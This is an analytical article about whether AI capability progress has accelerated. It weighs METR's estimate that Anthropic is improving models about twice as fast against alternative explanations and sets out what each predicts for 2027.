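Three METR researchers proposed an explanation in a note on 5 December, which METR labels as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. They think models differ both in how well they predict the next token, which loss measures, and in how effectively they use many tokens to work towards an answer. Progress in the second can raise test scores with little change in loss, as it did between GPT-4o and o3. Models can use as many output tokens as they need on the ECI and MCI, so both kinds of progress count towards their scores.

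In a hypothetical case, pretraining adds 2 points a year to a company's score and better use of tokens adds 12. A year later, pretraining adds 10 and better use of tokens adds 4. The total is 14 both times, although the gain from pretraining has grown fivefold. For the ECI to stay on its trend line in this way, gains from the use of tokens must have slowed just as gains from pretraining grew. This is what we would expect from the catch-up argument about reinforcement learning, though the timing may look like a suspicious coincidence.

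Researchers could test this by asking the newest models to answer without writing out any reasoning. Their scores should follow the loss and show a break in 2026. If they do not, the fall in loss may reflect a smaller gain in ability than it seems to, perhaps because models have become better specifically at predicting code like OpenAI's.

### Twice the pace at Anthropic

METR also looked inside Anthropic for an acceleration. A small team spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on test scores, compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a factor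 of 1.3 or 3.

The estimate is based on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Scores have risen 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give factors from 1.1 to 2.9. The factor is 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR suggests the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

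METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's old pace is 1 and its new pace is 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the increase, and without AI Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

Outsiders cannot check the 80 per cent figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. METR had far better access than anyone else outside the company has had, but readers can see only some of the reasons for its judgement.

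dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the scores METR did publish, as a mixture of a step and a new slope. Anthropic's Mythos models belong to a larger size class than its earlier Opus models, and a new size class can bring a jump that does not recur until the next one. METR's assessment argues against a jump alone. But a jump with Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits well. It relies on a guess about which of METR's anonymous models are Mythos models. If the guess is right, a forecaster who extends the factor of 1.9 is projecting a change of size as though it happened continuously.

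### One speed-up per company

A different objection appears in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that dates from 2024. In a comment on METR's assessment, nostalgebraist argues that the industry-wide speed-up in 2024 was really OpenAI's. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, by a similar factor of about two. On this view, two companies have each doubled their pace once, rather than the frontier doubling its pace twice. Anthropic's change may be the same move to large-scale reinforcement learning, made a year later.

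Epoch AI's scores broadly support this description:

| Company | Earlier ECI pace (points a year) | Later ECI pace (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2 (GPT-4, March 2023, to GPT-4o, August 2024) | 14 (o1, December 2024, to GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026) |
| Anthropic | 13 (Claude 3 Opus, February 2024, to Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025) | 22 (Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5, June 2026) |

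These figures use only the first and last model in each period, so they are sensitive to which models those are. If Anthropic's later period ends with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 instead, its pace is 18. OpenAI's earlier pace would be much higher if it included the jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Still, the two companies clearly did not speed up together.

An industry can appear to accelerate when the lead passes from one company to another. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd describes this effect in revenue. The combined revenue of the frontier companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share of revenue rose.

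METR's finding about compute does not refute nostalgebraist's view, because a company can move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning while its total grows no faster than before. METR thinks that factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration of late 2025, when the break occurred. Anthropic's record counts against nostalgebraist's view, since its scores rose slowly for seven months after it released its first reasoning model in February 2025. If reinforcement learning caused the late-2025 break, the cause was a large increase in its use rather than its introduction.

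The two explanations may both be partly true. Reinforcement learning could have started the break and AI assistance could have sustained it, which would fit METR's view that AI's share is larger now than in late 2025. The public scores can't be used to tell the explanations apart, because a single change of slope looks the same whatever caused it.

### What each explanation predicts for 2027

The explanations agree about the past and differ about the next year.

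| Explanation | Prediction for 2027 |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning was catching up | ECI progress slows from 14 towards 6 points a year, and the time horizon doubles about every seven months |
| OpenAI released a backlog | OpenAI's loss falls by 0.04 to 0.05 a year instead of 0.156, and Anthropic's is unaffected |
| The loss figures are an artefact | The break shrinks or disappears when OpenAI tests the same models on other text |
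| Mythos brought a jump | Anthropic's pace drops somewhat until it introduces another size class |
| Each company sped up once | OpenAI and Anthropic keep roughly their present pace, and slower developers may have a speed-up of their own |
| AI is speeding up research | Several companies speed up again, including those that have already done so |

The industry's best score will be a poor way to tell a one-off gain from a lasting change of pace. If Anthropic stays in front and keeps its present pace, the frontier will rise by perhaps 18 to 22 points a year instead of 14, even though no company has accelerated. Tracking each company's scores separately would avoid mistaking that rise for an acceleration.

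Steady progress would also be ambiguous, because it could result either from AI assistance that doubled the pace of research and then stopped growing or from a single switch to large-scale reinforcement learning. Of these explanations, only AI assistance that keeps increasing would lead to further acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

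The clearest test is OpenAI's loss, provided that the company keeps publishing it on the same text. If the backlog of unused ideas has run out, the loss at the end of 2027 should be only about 0.05 lower than a year earlier. If AI-assisted research has replaced the backlog, the loss should fall by 0.156 or more over that year, without drawing on another two years of unused ideas.
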